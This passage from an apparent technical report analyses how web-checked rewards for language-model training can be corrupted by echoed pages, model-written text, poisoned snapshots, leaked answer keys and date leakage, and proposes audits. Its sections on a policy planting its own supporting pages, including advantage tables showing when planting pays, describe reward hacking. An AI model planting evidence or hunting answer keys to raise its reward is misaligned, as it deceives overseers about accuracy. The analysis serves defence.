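Yang and colleagues rewarded their agents for matching known answers, so applying their findings to a verifier that searches for evidence is an inference. The inference is strongest for the crowding of search results. A verifier that searches with the text of a false claim uses almost the same words as the echoes, so they should rank near the top. The verifier in the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues reads eight passages, so eight echoes could fill the evidence set and keep out the page that contradicts the claim. The finding on early stopping is less likely to apply, because a verifier that always reads a fixed number of passages doesn't decide when to stop.

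Whether a verifier also treats copies as independent evidence depends on the model. The experiments by Metales and colleagues are closer to a verifier's task than EchoSpec is, because their judges had to accept or reject a given claim. Metales and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on the claims that the judge accepted. In the test with real articles and reprints, that model learned 82% of the false claims about invented people when the judge, phi4, received all the reports, and 16% when it received one per group. A judge's mistakes about copies can therefore end up in a trained model, although this experiment trained the model directly on accepted claims and did not use reinforcement learning.

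None of these experiments tested whether a policy learns to prefer claims that many pages repeat. It plausibly would, because a widely repeated error would pass the check more often than an error that appears on one page, and group-relative training would reinforce the rollouts that state it.

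## Model-written text that returns as evidence

A web page that seems to confirm a model's claim sometimes repeats the model's own output. Suppose a chatbot invents a date, somebody publishes the answer, and a verifier later finds that page. The date now appears to have support, although the chatbot is its only source. A policy in training could also create such support directly by changing the web pages that its verifier searches.

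### When a policy could plant its own evidence

WebGPT had live access to the web even during training, which led Nakano and colleagues to point out in 2021 that a model with access to online forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. They thought reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior once the model tried it by chance, even if no human demonstrator had done it.

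The WebGPT paper describes the risk from WebGPT itself as very low. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, so it couldn't edit anything directly, and it seemed far too weak to get around those limits. But the paper says developers should need stronger proof of safety before giving more capable models access to the web, even in training. It also suggests tripwire tests to catch exploitative behavior early.

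Many current agents can fill in forms and run code, so the limits on WebGPT's tools no longer offer much reassurance about agents in general. No experiment appears to have tested whether a web-checked reward teaches a policy to plant its own evidence, so any account of when this could happen is an inference from how these rewards work.

To plant evidence, the policy needs some way to change a public page, and the verifier has to retrieve that page before it computes the reward. The Meta system checks an answer within seconds, but a search engine will often take much longer to index a new page. Editing a page that already ranks well could work faster if the verifier fetches the live version.

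The page also has to help the rollout that planted it more than it helps the other rollouts in the group. Suppose one of eight rollouts plants a page that supports a false claim, and each rollout gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows the resulting advantage for the rollout that planted the page.

| What happens | Author's advantage |
|---|---|
| All eight make the claim, and the verifier finds the page for all of them | 0 |
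| All eight make the claim, but the page counts only for the author, who cites it | +0.875 |
| Four make the claim and get credit, and the other four get 0 | +0.5, the same as for the three that planted nothing |
| All eight get credit, but the author loses 0.05 for taking extra steps | −0.044 |

If the verifier runs its own searches, a planted page can also benefit rollouts that didn't plant it. Training then reinforces the false claim more reliably than the planting. A small penalty for extra steps could strongly discourage planting, because dividing by the group's standard deviation turns the planting rollout's advantage from −0.044 into −2.6. The danger is greatest when the policy supplies its own citations, as WebGPT did, because a planted page may then count only for the rollout that made it.

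A page written during one rollout can also raise rewards later in training if it stays online. The resulting updates reinforce what the later rollouts did, such as making the claim or looking up the page, but they don't reinforce the earlier rollout that wrote it.

### Pages created from search queries

An agent can leave text on the web even without a tool meant for writing. In March 2026, Anthropic described an accidental case from its tests on BrowseComp, a benchmark of long searches that the CaRR team also used to test its models. Some shopping sites automatically turn each search query into a lasting page that search engines can index. Earlier agents' queries had created such pages, and later agents working on the same puzzles found them.

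The pages could reveal how earlier agents had broken a puzzle into parts and what they had guessed, even if they didn't contain the answer. One agent correctly concluded that other AI agents had searched for the same puzzle and that the pages weren't real matches. Anthropic also found that blocking particular web addresses wasn't enough to solve the problem.

This happened in testing, and nobody has reported a reward rising because of it. But it shows that an agent that can only search can still change the pool of evidence, because some sites publish what visitors search for. If a policy's query contains a wrong guess, the resulting page repeats the guess in almost the same words a verifier would use to check it. A careful verifier should dismiss a page with no content beyond the query, but one that accepts loose matches might not.

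Group-relative training would probably do little to encourage such queries. The pages would mostly help later rollouts, whichever rollout had created them.

### How much of the web models now write

Ordinary publishing puts far more model-written text online. According to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, about half of newly published articles are primarily AI-generated. Graphite, a marketing firm that specializes in search rankings, ran three AI detectors on 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The AI-generated share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed at around half since early 2025.

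Graphite's figure is well below one widely repeated forecast. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 Europol report's forecast that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. Graphite counted only new articles, so the share among all pages, including decades of older ones, should be lower.

For a verifier, the share of AI-generated pages in its search results matters more than their share of the whole web. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* reported that most AI-generated articles in an earlier Graphite study did not appear in Google results or ChatGPT's answers. Yet in *RAG Collapse*, Graphite researchers Druck and Smith (2026) classified 38.9% of the references that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. Both findings can be right, because the few AI-generated articles that rank well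 could still account for many of the citations.

The share of AI-generated pages in a verifier's evidence may be lower than 42.7%. Most questions in that study asked for comparisons of products, businesses or other named things, which marketers have a reason to target. The June figure was 45.8% for these questions and 27.5% for more general ones, such as how to improve a personal brand. Druck and Smith left out factual questions with one right answer, which are closer to what a verifier checks. They also counted a page as AI-generated if the detector, GPTZero, labeled it "mixed".

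Detectors make mistakes too. Graphite's earlier study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, relied on one detector, and its estimates averaged 3.3 percentage points higher than those from the three combined. Druck and Smith note that detectors are easy to fool with deliberate changes or text from unfamiliar models, and that researchers have studied them less on text that a model writes and a person edits. Studies also differ in what they count as AI text. Graphite counts articles that are primarily AI-generated, while Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) counts pages that AI probably wrote or substantially edited.

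An AI-written page can be accurate, so none of these shares measures how much of the evidence is false. But such pages can contain the same errors even when their owners didn't copy each other, which is a problem for a verifier. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong founding date for a company in 30% of its answers, and twenty websites each ask it separately. On average, six of them will publish the wrong date, in different words and under different owners. A program that groups copies by origin would probably treat them as six independent sources.

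### Answers based on a model's own articles

Druck and Smith simulated what happens when a model's search returns articles based on its own answers. Each simulation started with the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. A model answered the question ten times from those pages and then expanded one or more of its answers into articles. These articles replaced some or all of the original pages, or joined them in a searchable collection. The model then answered the question again.

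The researchers call a question collapsed when its ten answers become essentially the same. Answers to a comparison question must all name the same things, while for a general question, every pair of answers in a sample must be paraphrases of each other. Of 1,528 simulations covering 1,019 different questions, 79.6% ended in collapse.

| Simulation | Comparison questions collapsed, start to end (%) | General questions collapsed, start to end (%) |
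|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat, all pages replaced each round | 3.0 to 88.1 | 29.8 to 91.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat, one page replaced each round | 3.0 to 88.1 | 21.1 to 94.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat, articles added and searched | 2.0 to 77.2 | 31.6 to 75.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one page replaced each round | 3.3 to 80.0 | 6.7 to 68.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one page replaced each round | 1.7 to 91.7 | 11.1 to 97.8 |

In a control without new articles, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would produce.

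One question was who the best streamers on Twitch currently are. At first, five of the ten answers mentioned xQc, and many mentioned Ninja. After five rounds, all ten mentioned xQc and none mentioned Ninja. When the researchers repeated this simulation nine times, a different set of streamers remained each time. A chance detail in one early answer can therefore become a permanent part of later ones.

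A single article had a surprisingly large effect. When one article replaced an original page, 22.8% of the comparison questions collapsed, compared with 28.7% when articles replaced every page. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time they were available, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones.

Part of the difference comes from how directly the articles answer the question. But when Druck and Smith compared only pages with top scores for directness, organization and relevance, the model still cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and original pages 13.3%. In a regression that controlled for eight measures of quality, the citation rate was 26 percentage points higher for articles the model had written itself, while AI authorship alone added nothing. The researchers can't tell whether the model favors its own articles for their style or because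 their content matches how it would answer anyway.

The simulations exaggerate the problem in one way, because they add no new human-written pages. They don't show that collapse is already happening on the real web, or that collapsed answers are less accurate. A question about the best streamers, for example, has no correct answer, so it can't be used to measure a loss of accuracy. A false detail could become entrenched in the same way, but the study didn't test this.

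Models' preference for their own articles could matter for rewards if it also affects verdicts. A verifier is often closely related to the policy. For example, Qwen3-32B checked answers from Qwen3-8B in the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues. If the verifier gave extra weight to pages written by related models, it would tend to confirm errors those models share with the policy. Druck and Smith tested only whether models favor their own articles and left preferences between models to future work.

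### Search results change before accuracy does

Accuracy figures may not show that model-written pages make up a growing share of the evidence. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, and collected ten web pages for each from Google. They then added one synthetic page per question in each of twenty rounds, until two-thirds of the pages were synthetic.

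In the first experiment, GPT-5-nano, acting as a search-optimization specialist, combined several of the original pages into a new article and worked in their distinctive keywords. One search method was BM25, the keyword matching that the binary reward also uses, and the other had a language model rank the pages.

| Synthetic share of all pages | Synthetic share of top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of top ten, model ranking | Answer accuracy, BM25 | Answer accuracy, model ranking |
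|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

By the end, about eight of the top ten results were synthetic, whereas random selection would have returned between six and seven. Accuracy barely changed, partly because the synthetic pages contained the right answer more often. A language-model judge found it in 66.8% of them, compared with 51.7% of the original pages. But any information in the twenty new pages that wasn't in the ten originals came from GPT-5-nano, so their agreement added very little evidence.

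In the second experiment, the model wrote engaging articles without using the originals and replaced key facts with plausible wrong ones. These pages made up 24.3% of BM25's top ten when they were half of the pool and 19.0% when they were two-thirds. The language-model ranking kept them below 0.1%. Even with BM25, they made up at most 0.5% of the sources cited in the answers, and accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%.

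This was a fairly mild test, because the judge still found the right answer in 38.4% of the altered pages, and a page written from scratch may match a question less well than a real article does. In the GPE benchmark described earlier, the most damaging documents were real articles with a few facts changed. The result therefore doesn't show that ranking by a language model would keep out a carefully altered article.

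### Whether search methods prefer model-written text

Earlier studies found that neural retrievers, which match pages to queries by meaning, tend to rank model-written text above human text with the same meaning. Keyword methods seemed to rank human text higher. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* that which kind of text keyword methods rank higher depends on who writes the query.

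Llama 3 rewrote the documents in eight collections without changing the meaning, and GPT-4 rewrote the queries. The preference scale runs from −1 to +1, with positive values favoring human-written documents. The table gives the results for BM25 on five of the collections.

| Collection | Human-written queries | Queries rewritten by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE (forum questions) | 0.366 | 0.014 |
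| MS MARCO (web searches) | 0.346 | 0.194 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 0.118 | −0.016 |
| FEVER (claims to check) | 0.087 | −0.002 |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 0.042 | −0.035 |

The preference for human text shrank in all eight collections but clearly reversed in only two, HotpotQA and SCIDOCS, and those reversals were small. With model-written queries, BM25 was therefore closer to neutral than to favoring model-written text.

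Huang and colleagues explain this by the match between the vocabulary of the queries and that of the documents. For one keyword method, called query likelihood, they show that the average score can't exceed

$$-\mathrm{KL}(P_Q \,\|\, P_D) + \sum_w P_Q(w)\log P_Q(w)$$

where $P_Q(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$ in queries and $P_D(w)$ is its frequency in documents. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of frequencies match and grows as they differ. The second term depends only on the queries, so the limit is highest for documents that use the same words as the queries. In the experiments, the difference in KL between human and model-written documents correlated with the measured preference at 0.93 to 0.96 for four keyword methods.

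This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that BM25 strongly favored synthetic pages. But the pages in that study contained keywords chosen to rank well, while Huang and colleagues only reworded existing text. When Yu and colleagues used altered pages written without the originals, BM25 returned fewer of them than expected by chance. The advantage seems to come from matching the query's words, and model-written pages often have this advantage because their publishers want them to rank.

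A verifier usually searches with text written by the policy or an extraction model, so its queries resemble GPT-4's queries more than a person's. Keyword search therefore may not favor human-written sources.

### A simple loop

A small calculation shows how repeated publishing could affect support for a false claim. Suppose a share $s$ of the pages on a subject supports the claim, and the rest contradict it. In each round, model-written pages replace a randomly chosen fifth of all pages. Before writing each new page, the model samples three pages. It asserts the false claim if a verifier reading those three would accept it, and otherwise writes the truth.

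If one supporting page is enough for the verifier, the false claim passes with probability $1-(1-s)^3$, and the new share is

$$s' = 0.8s + 0.2\left[1-(1-s)^3\right]$$

Starting from 10%, the share rises to 13.4% after one round and 17.8% after two. If the verifier requires two of the three pages to support the claim, the formula becomes

$$s' = 0.8s + 0.2\left(3s^2-2s^3\right)$$

and the share falls. The last column of the table returns to the one-page rule, but adds accurate new human pages that replace another fifth of the pool in each round.

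| Round | One supporting page is enough | Majority of three | One page is enough, with new human pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 13.4% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 4.2% | 18.0% |
| 10 | 71.9% | 1.5% | 26.5% |

Majority rule reduces the claim's share of pages if it starts below one half and increases it if it starts above. A myth that 60% of pages repeat would reach about 74% after ten rounds. The rule treats true claims the same way, so a correct new finding that 10% of pages report would also fall to 1.5%.

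The one-page result pessimistically assumes that the model always picks the false version when the three pages disagree and the verifier would accept either. If the model chose at random, the share would rise only from 10% to 10.7% in the first round and eventually settle at one half. A policy could still lean toward the false version if that version were easier to support or more common in its earlier training.

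The calculation also treats every page as equally likely to appear in search results. If search results favor model-written pages, as in the first experiment by Yu and colleagues, a false claim that models repeat would spread faster. A round would probably last as long as it takes one model's output to reach the web and a later model's verifier to search it, which could be months.

A rule that rejects only contradicted claims works well when every page either supports or contradicts the claim. A false claim then passes only if all three sampled pages support it, which happens 0.1% of the time at $s = 0.1$. The rule works badly when most pages don't mention the claim. If 10% of pages support it, 10% contradict it and 80% don't mention it, the chance that none of three pages contradicts it is $0.9^3$, or 73%. The share of supporting pages then rises from 10% to 22.6% in a single round.

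### How much new human reporting would help

Accurate human pages slow the spread in the loop but don't necessarily stop it. Let $m$ be the share of pages that model text replaces in each round and $h$ the share that accurate human pages replace. When $s$ is small, the chance of finding at least one supporting page among three is about $3s$, so under the one-page rule

$$s' \approx (1-m-h)s + 3ms = (1+2m-h)s$$

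The false claim's share shrinks only if $h$ is more than twice $m$. When the two are equal, as in the table, the share levels off at about 38%. If the verifier reads eight pages and accepts a claim when any of them supports it, $h$ would have to be more than seven times $m$. Graphite estimates that humans and AI produce roughly equal numbers of new articles, a ratio well below both thresholds. The comparison is loose, because many AI articles are accurate and most articles of either kind are unrelated to any given claim.

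A more detailed simulation also suggests that careful selection matters as much as the amount of AI text. In *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI*, Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) modeled how two good answers and one bad answer on a new topic spread among the web, a search engine, a training set and a language model. They compared a web without AI answers, a present-day version in which people mostly reuse search results, and a future version in which people mostly reuse AI answers and check them less.

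The present-day version ended with fewer bad answers than the web without AI. The future version ended with about ten times as many as either. But Garetto and colleagues changed several settings at once, including how carefully people choose what to repost. An answer's chance of being reposted depends on

$$r_c = \frac{q_c + C}{\sum_i (q_i + C)}$$

where $q_c$ is its quality and a larger $C$ means less careful selection. The best answer has a quality of 0.5 and the bad one 0.1. In the present-day version, $C$ is 0.1 for AI answers, which makes the bad answer a third as likely to be reposted as the best one. In the future version, $C$ is 1 and the ratio is almost three-quarters. Much of the damage may therefore come from weaker checking.

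Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of simple text generators. Repeatedly training models on unfiltered output gradually removes rare forms from the text, which is a form of model collapse. Richer structure can survive when published text is selected for quality or correctness. A web-checked reward selects for agreement with what is already online, so it helps only where the existing pages are mostly right.

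New topics are the hardest case. In simulations by Garetto and colleagues, chance decided much of what happened in the first ten days, and a bad answer could get ahead by being repeated early. Declining to answer while there was little information made this less likely but left more questions unanswered. They also studied real questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and found that good answers take considerable time and effort to appear. A verifier that checks claims about a new topic in its first days may therefore find model-written pages before anyone has published a reliable account. Restricting the verifier to pages saved before a cut-off date would keep out later model-written text, but it would also exclude a reliable account published after that date.

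## Stored evidence, cut-off dates and independent audits

A developer can keep newly written pages away from the verifier with a *frozen corpus* or a publication cut-off. A frozen corpus is a pool of evidence that the developer saves on one date and doesn't change during training. With a publication cut-off, the verifier still searches the live web but ignores pages dated after a chosen day. Both methods restrict the evidence pool itself, so a developer can combine them with the earlier defenses that filter retrieved passages or vote among them.

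### Building a frozen corpus

The developer searches the web for every training prompt and saves the text of the pages, including some irrelevant or misleading ones to keep the search realistic. The developer then removes duplicates and splits the text into passages for a search index. During training, the verifier searches only that index, and so does the policy if it has a search tool. The cache behind the binary reward is a small example. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe its documents as reliable, although they came from ordinary Google results.

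In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues built a more carefully checked corpus for testing search agents. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it find pages that supported every clue. Student annotators then checked the pages.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 |
| o3 proposed supporting pages | 1,142 |
| The team managed to save every page | 1,005 |
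| Annotators confirmed that the evidence was complete | 830 |

The finished corpus has 100,195 documents. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it received the supporting documents directly, so the corpus contains what an agent needs. But the checking took more than 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question. At that rate, 10,000 training prompts would take 4,000 hours, so developers will probably leave most training corpora unchecked.

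### Which threats remain

A frozen corpus excludes pages written during training. If a rollout edits a public page, or a shopping site turns an agent's query into a new page, the verifier never sees the change. But the corpus keeps everything that was already online on the day of the snapshot, including planted pages and copies. A website might delete a planted page a week later, but the verifier can keep rewarding the false claim based on the saved copy until training ends.

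| Threat | Frozen corpus | Live search with a cut-off at the claim's date |
|---|---|---|
| Pages written during training | Stops them | Stops them if their dates are right |
| Pages planted earlier | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| Planted pages with a false early date | Keeps those already saved | Can admit new ones at any time |
| Old pages with new text | Keeps the saved version | Can admit the new text |
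| Selective citation | No effect | No effect |
| Copies of a claim | Keeps those already saved | Removes those dated after the claim |

A frozen corpus makes selective citation easier to study, though it doesn't prevent it. The developer can search the same corpus again with different wording or apply the estimator for one-sided searches. If a page turns out to be false, the developer can delete it and recompute every reward that depended on it.

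### A cut-off for each claim

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check claims by searching the live web. The cut-off for each claim is the date it was released. Their system removes search results that are dated after the cut-off or that it can't date, and it checks the date again when the model tries to open a page. It also blocks fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, so the model can't copy a professional verdict.

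The reward depends mainly on whether the model's verdict matches a human label, so a planted page can't get a wrong verdict rewarded. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 57.7% to 70.4%. The gain averaged 17.5 percentage points on the three benchmarks that also supplied training claims and 7.9 points on the other three. The cut-off applied both before and after reinforcement learning, so these gains don't measure the cut-off's effect.

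In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) looked for publication dates for 5,565 pieces of evidence in AVeriTeC. They found a trustworthy date on the page for 40%. Another 40% had only the date an archive saved them, which gives the latest possible publication date, and 19% had no date at all. After they removed the evidence they couldn't show was published before the claim, 54% of claims had none left.

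| Evidence given to Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts, all claims (%) | Correct verdicts, claims with some earlier evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 84.4 | 85.5 |
| Only evidence dated before the claim | 78.2 | 82.4 |

Without any evidence, the model was right on 75.3% of all claims. Lu and Setiawan treat the gap between the rows as hindsight that inflates benchmark scores, but it also means that the cut-off makes a reward's verdicts less accurate. Much of this loss comes from missing dates rather than from pages published after the cut-off. A system that rejects undated pages, as OpenFC does, could therefore lose a lot of good evidence.

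A cut-off can also preserve outdated conclusions. In April 2020, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. It allowed them again in May 2021, when the lab-leak hypothesis had begun to attract serious attention. A verifier limited to pages from April 2020 might reward a policy for treating the question as settled.

A cut-off on pages also doesn't remove what the verifier remembers from training. When Lu and Setiawan hid the names in claims and supplied no evidence, the share of true claims that Qwen3-14B recognized fell from 42% to 13%. They attribute most of the fall to the loss of cues for remembered outcomes.

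### Why page dates fail

Search engines' date filters let through a lot of information from after the cut-off. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters on almost 400 forecasting questions with known outcomes, setting each cut-off at the day the question opened. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

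Some publishers had updated old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Elsewhere, the article was old but a sidebar linked to recent news. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by putting an early date on a planted page.

Ranking can also reflect later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned prominent results about US politics, although the date gained its political meaning only in January 2021. These problems affect QuanTemp++, a collection of numerical claims that the OpenFC team used in training. According to *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), its evidence came from searches with a date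 filter. Lu and Setiawan found that only 4.1% of the evidence had a later date, but a date check can't detect new text on an old page.

Several checks together work better than one. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a search engine's date filter with a language model that checks the results for information from after the cut-off date. It also limits other tools to data from before the cut-off and blocks the sites that publish the outcomes. *OracleProto* (2026) reports an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. A language model flagged 137 as containing facts from after the cut-off. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no such facts in 1,000 of the remaining results.

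That is a leakage rate of 1.37%, but a search agent reads many results. If leaks were independent, an agent that read 50 results would have a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak. In practice, leaks probably cluster on certain subjects, which would make the chance lower for most questions.

### Poisoned snapshots

Saving pages gives an opening to attackers who can predict what a developer will save. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two such attacks on the large datasets used to train models.

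Split-view poisoning is possible when a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses instead of saved content. Some of the domains expire, an attacker buys them, and anyone who later downloads the dataset gets whatever the attacker has put on them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. Earlier research had found that share large enough for some attacks.

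Frontrunning targets collections that save a site at predictable times. Wikipedia's snapshot process visited articles in a documented order, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the snapshot stays in the saved copy.

The researchers recommended countering split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the content) for each item, so that a downloader can detect changes. They suggested countering frontrunning by saving articles in random order, or by waiting before adding new edits so that trusted editors can revert malicious ones first. Six of the ten datasets they studied adopted the integrity checks, and the researchers supplied a patch for the most popular download tool.

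Some newer collections for search agents avoid split-view poisoning by storing the text itself. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), for instance, serves saved copies of pages from two existing web crawls, partly because live pages change or disappear. A hash check shows only that a page hasn't changed since somebody saved it, so a page that was already false will still pass. A developer could reduce the risk of frontrunning by saving each page twice, a few weeks apart, and keeping only the passages that appear in both versions, but this wouldn't help against a planted page that nobody corrects.

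### Answer keys on the web

A live search can also return the test question together with its answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues named this problem search-time contamination (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025). For about 3% of questions on three common benchmarks, agents found the answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Accuracy on those questions dropped by about 15% when the researchers blocked the site.

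In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical benchmarks and estimated that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. They distinguished pages that only identify the benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that also give the answer. Only the last kind consistently helped the agents. In 39 searches on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 7.7% just before an agent found such a page to 89.7% just after.

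Frequent leaks don't always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it. Limiting the sources doesn't reliably prevent leaks. A third agent, Valyu, had no leaks on MedQA, apparently because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, which takes its questions from PubMed articles. Some of those leaks may be harmless for fact-checking, since the article behind a question can be its primary source.

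Contamination matters for training whenever the reward depends on known answers, as in CaRR and OpenFC. A rollout that finds an answer key gets full credit, so group-relative training could teach the policy to look for exam sites instead of evidence. This is an inference, because both contamination studies tested finished agents. A frozen corpus prevents the problem only if the developer removes the answer keys before saving the pages.

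### Stored and live evidence compared

A stored collection can be large and still lack the right pages. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) describes a collection of documents from before each claim, saved so that participants wouldn't have to pay for Google searches. The organizers even used the annotators' questions and answers to find pages. But *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 99 claims with cited web pages and found that the collection had every cited page for only 39 claims and none for 33, although it held over 700 documents per claim on average. The shared task paper also notes that the collection makes other routes to the right verdict harder to find.

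Stored evidence probably covers obscure claims worst. BrowseComp-Plus lost a third of its questions because the team couldn't find, save or confirm all the evidence, and a training corpus built the same way would lose its hardest prompts.

The closest comparisons of stored and live search measure an agent's answers rather than a verifier's verdicts. On the stored BrowseComp-Plus corpus, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with keyword search and 70.1% with a search method that matches meaning. Chen, Ma and colleagues report 59.9% for the same model with live Google search. The choice of search method therefore made a bigger difference than the switch from stored to live pages. The corpus also has an advantage over the web, because the team made sure it contained the answers.

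*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one trained 8-billion-parameter model with search over stored pages and with live web search. With live search, the model scored 1.4 to 8.2 points lower on five of six benchmarks and the same on the sixth, and its average fell from 61.1 to 57.0. The paper treats the two sets of results as consistent because the model was strong and weak on the same benchmarks in both. But a developer who tested only on stored pages would have overestimated how well the model works on the live web.

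Evidence on training without the live web is mixed. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that 7-billion-parameter agents trained with static or simulated pages did worse than those trained on the live web. These agents came from different projects, so other differences in their training may explain part of the gap. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter agent that learned entirely from prepared examples and preference pairs and was still competitive. In *ClueFlow* (2026), the same training method produced one agent that scored 54.4% on live BrowseComp and another that scored 59.8% on BrowseComp-Plus. This comparison is also loose, because the agents were trained on different questions and the two benchmarks don't have the same question set.

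A policy that answers from memory avoids this mismatch because only its verifier uses the stored pages. If the policy has a search tool, the developer could let it search the live web and restrict only the verifier to the stored pages. But true claims from new pages would then fail if the reward requires supporting evidence.

### Auditing a trained policy

Neither storing evidence nor setting a cut-off date removes false pages that were there from the start, so the developer also needs to check whether a rising reward reflects more accurate answers. One way is to re-score the answers against a second evidence pool that was not used in training.

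1. Before training, the developer saves a second pool, preferably from other publishers and with a different search method.
2. At regular intervals, the current policy answers a fixed set of prompts that aren't in the training data.
3. The usual verifier scores the claims against each pool. Any difference comes from the evidence, because the verifier and the claims are the same. Having other judge models read the original evidence tests for errors of judgment instead.
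4. People check a random sample of the claims. They can search anywhere, and they don't know the verifier's verdicts or which version of the policy wrote each answer.
5. The developer tracks the gap $G_t = R_t - A_t$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $A_t$ is the audited accuracy.

The change in the gap matters more than its size, because the second pool won't cover every true claim and there may be a gap even before training. The developer also shouldn't use the audit to choose which version of the policy to keep, because repeated selection would gradually favor versions that exploit the second pool's errors too.

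Suppose the reward is the share of claims that pass, and the audit gives these results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Audited accuracy | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| False claims that pass, at least | 6% | 66% |

The reward rose by 20 points and accuracy by three. The last row is calculated from the others. After training, 29% of claims are false. Even if the verifier accepted every true claim, it must also have accepted false ones amounting to 19% of all claims. If it rejected some true claims, it accepted even more false ones.

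### How many claims to check

Showing that accuracy really rose from 0.68 to 0.71 takes a large sample. With separate random samples from the two versions, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of claims needed from each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.68(0.32)+0.71(0.29)]}{(0.71-0.68)^2} \approx 3{,}700$$

With only 500 claims from each, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −3 to +9 points, so the developer couldn't tell whether accuracy had improved.

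The formula also assumes that claims are independent, but claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. With ten claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required sample nearly doubles to about 7,000 claims, or 700 answers, from each version.

Using the same prompts for both versions can help. Suppose each prompt asks for a single fact, 9% of the answers change from wrong to right, and 6% change from right to wrong. About 1,300 prompts are then enough to detect the three-point gain.

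Detecting reward hacking takes far fewer checks. With 200 independent claims from each version, the interval for the change in accuracy would be about −6 to +12 points. That is too wide to show an improvement, but it excludes the 20-point rise in the reward.

The developer can also combine human checks with automatic ones. Let $\bar v$ be the share of all audited claims that pass against the second pool. For each of the $n$ claims that people check, let $h_i$ be the human verdict and $v_i$ the automatic one, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The corrected accuracy is

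$$\hat A = \bar v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - v_i)$$

Suppose, for example, that 78% of 20,000 claims pass. People check 400 of the claims, rejecting 36 that passed and accepting 8 that failed. The correction is $(8-36)/400 = -0.07$, which lowers the estimate to 0.71, with a margin of error of about 3.2 points. Using only the 400 human checks would give a margin of 4.4 points.

### False pages in both pools

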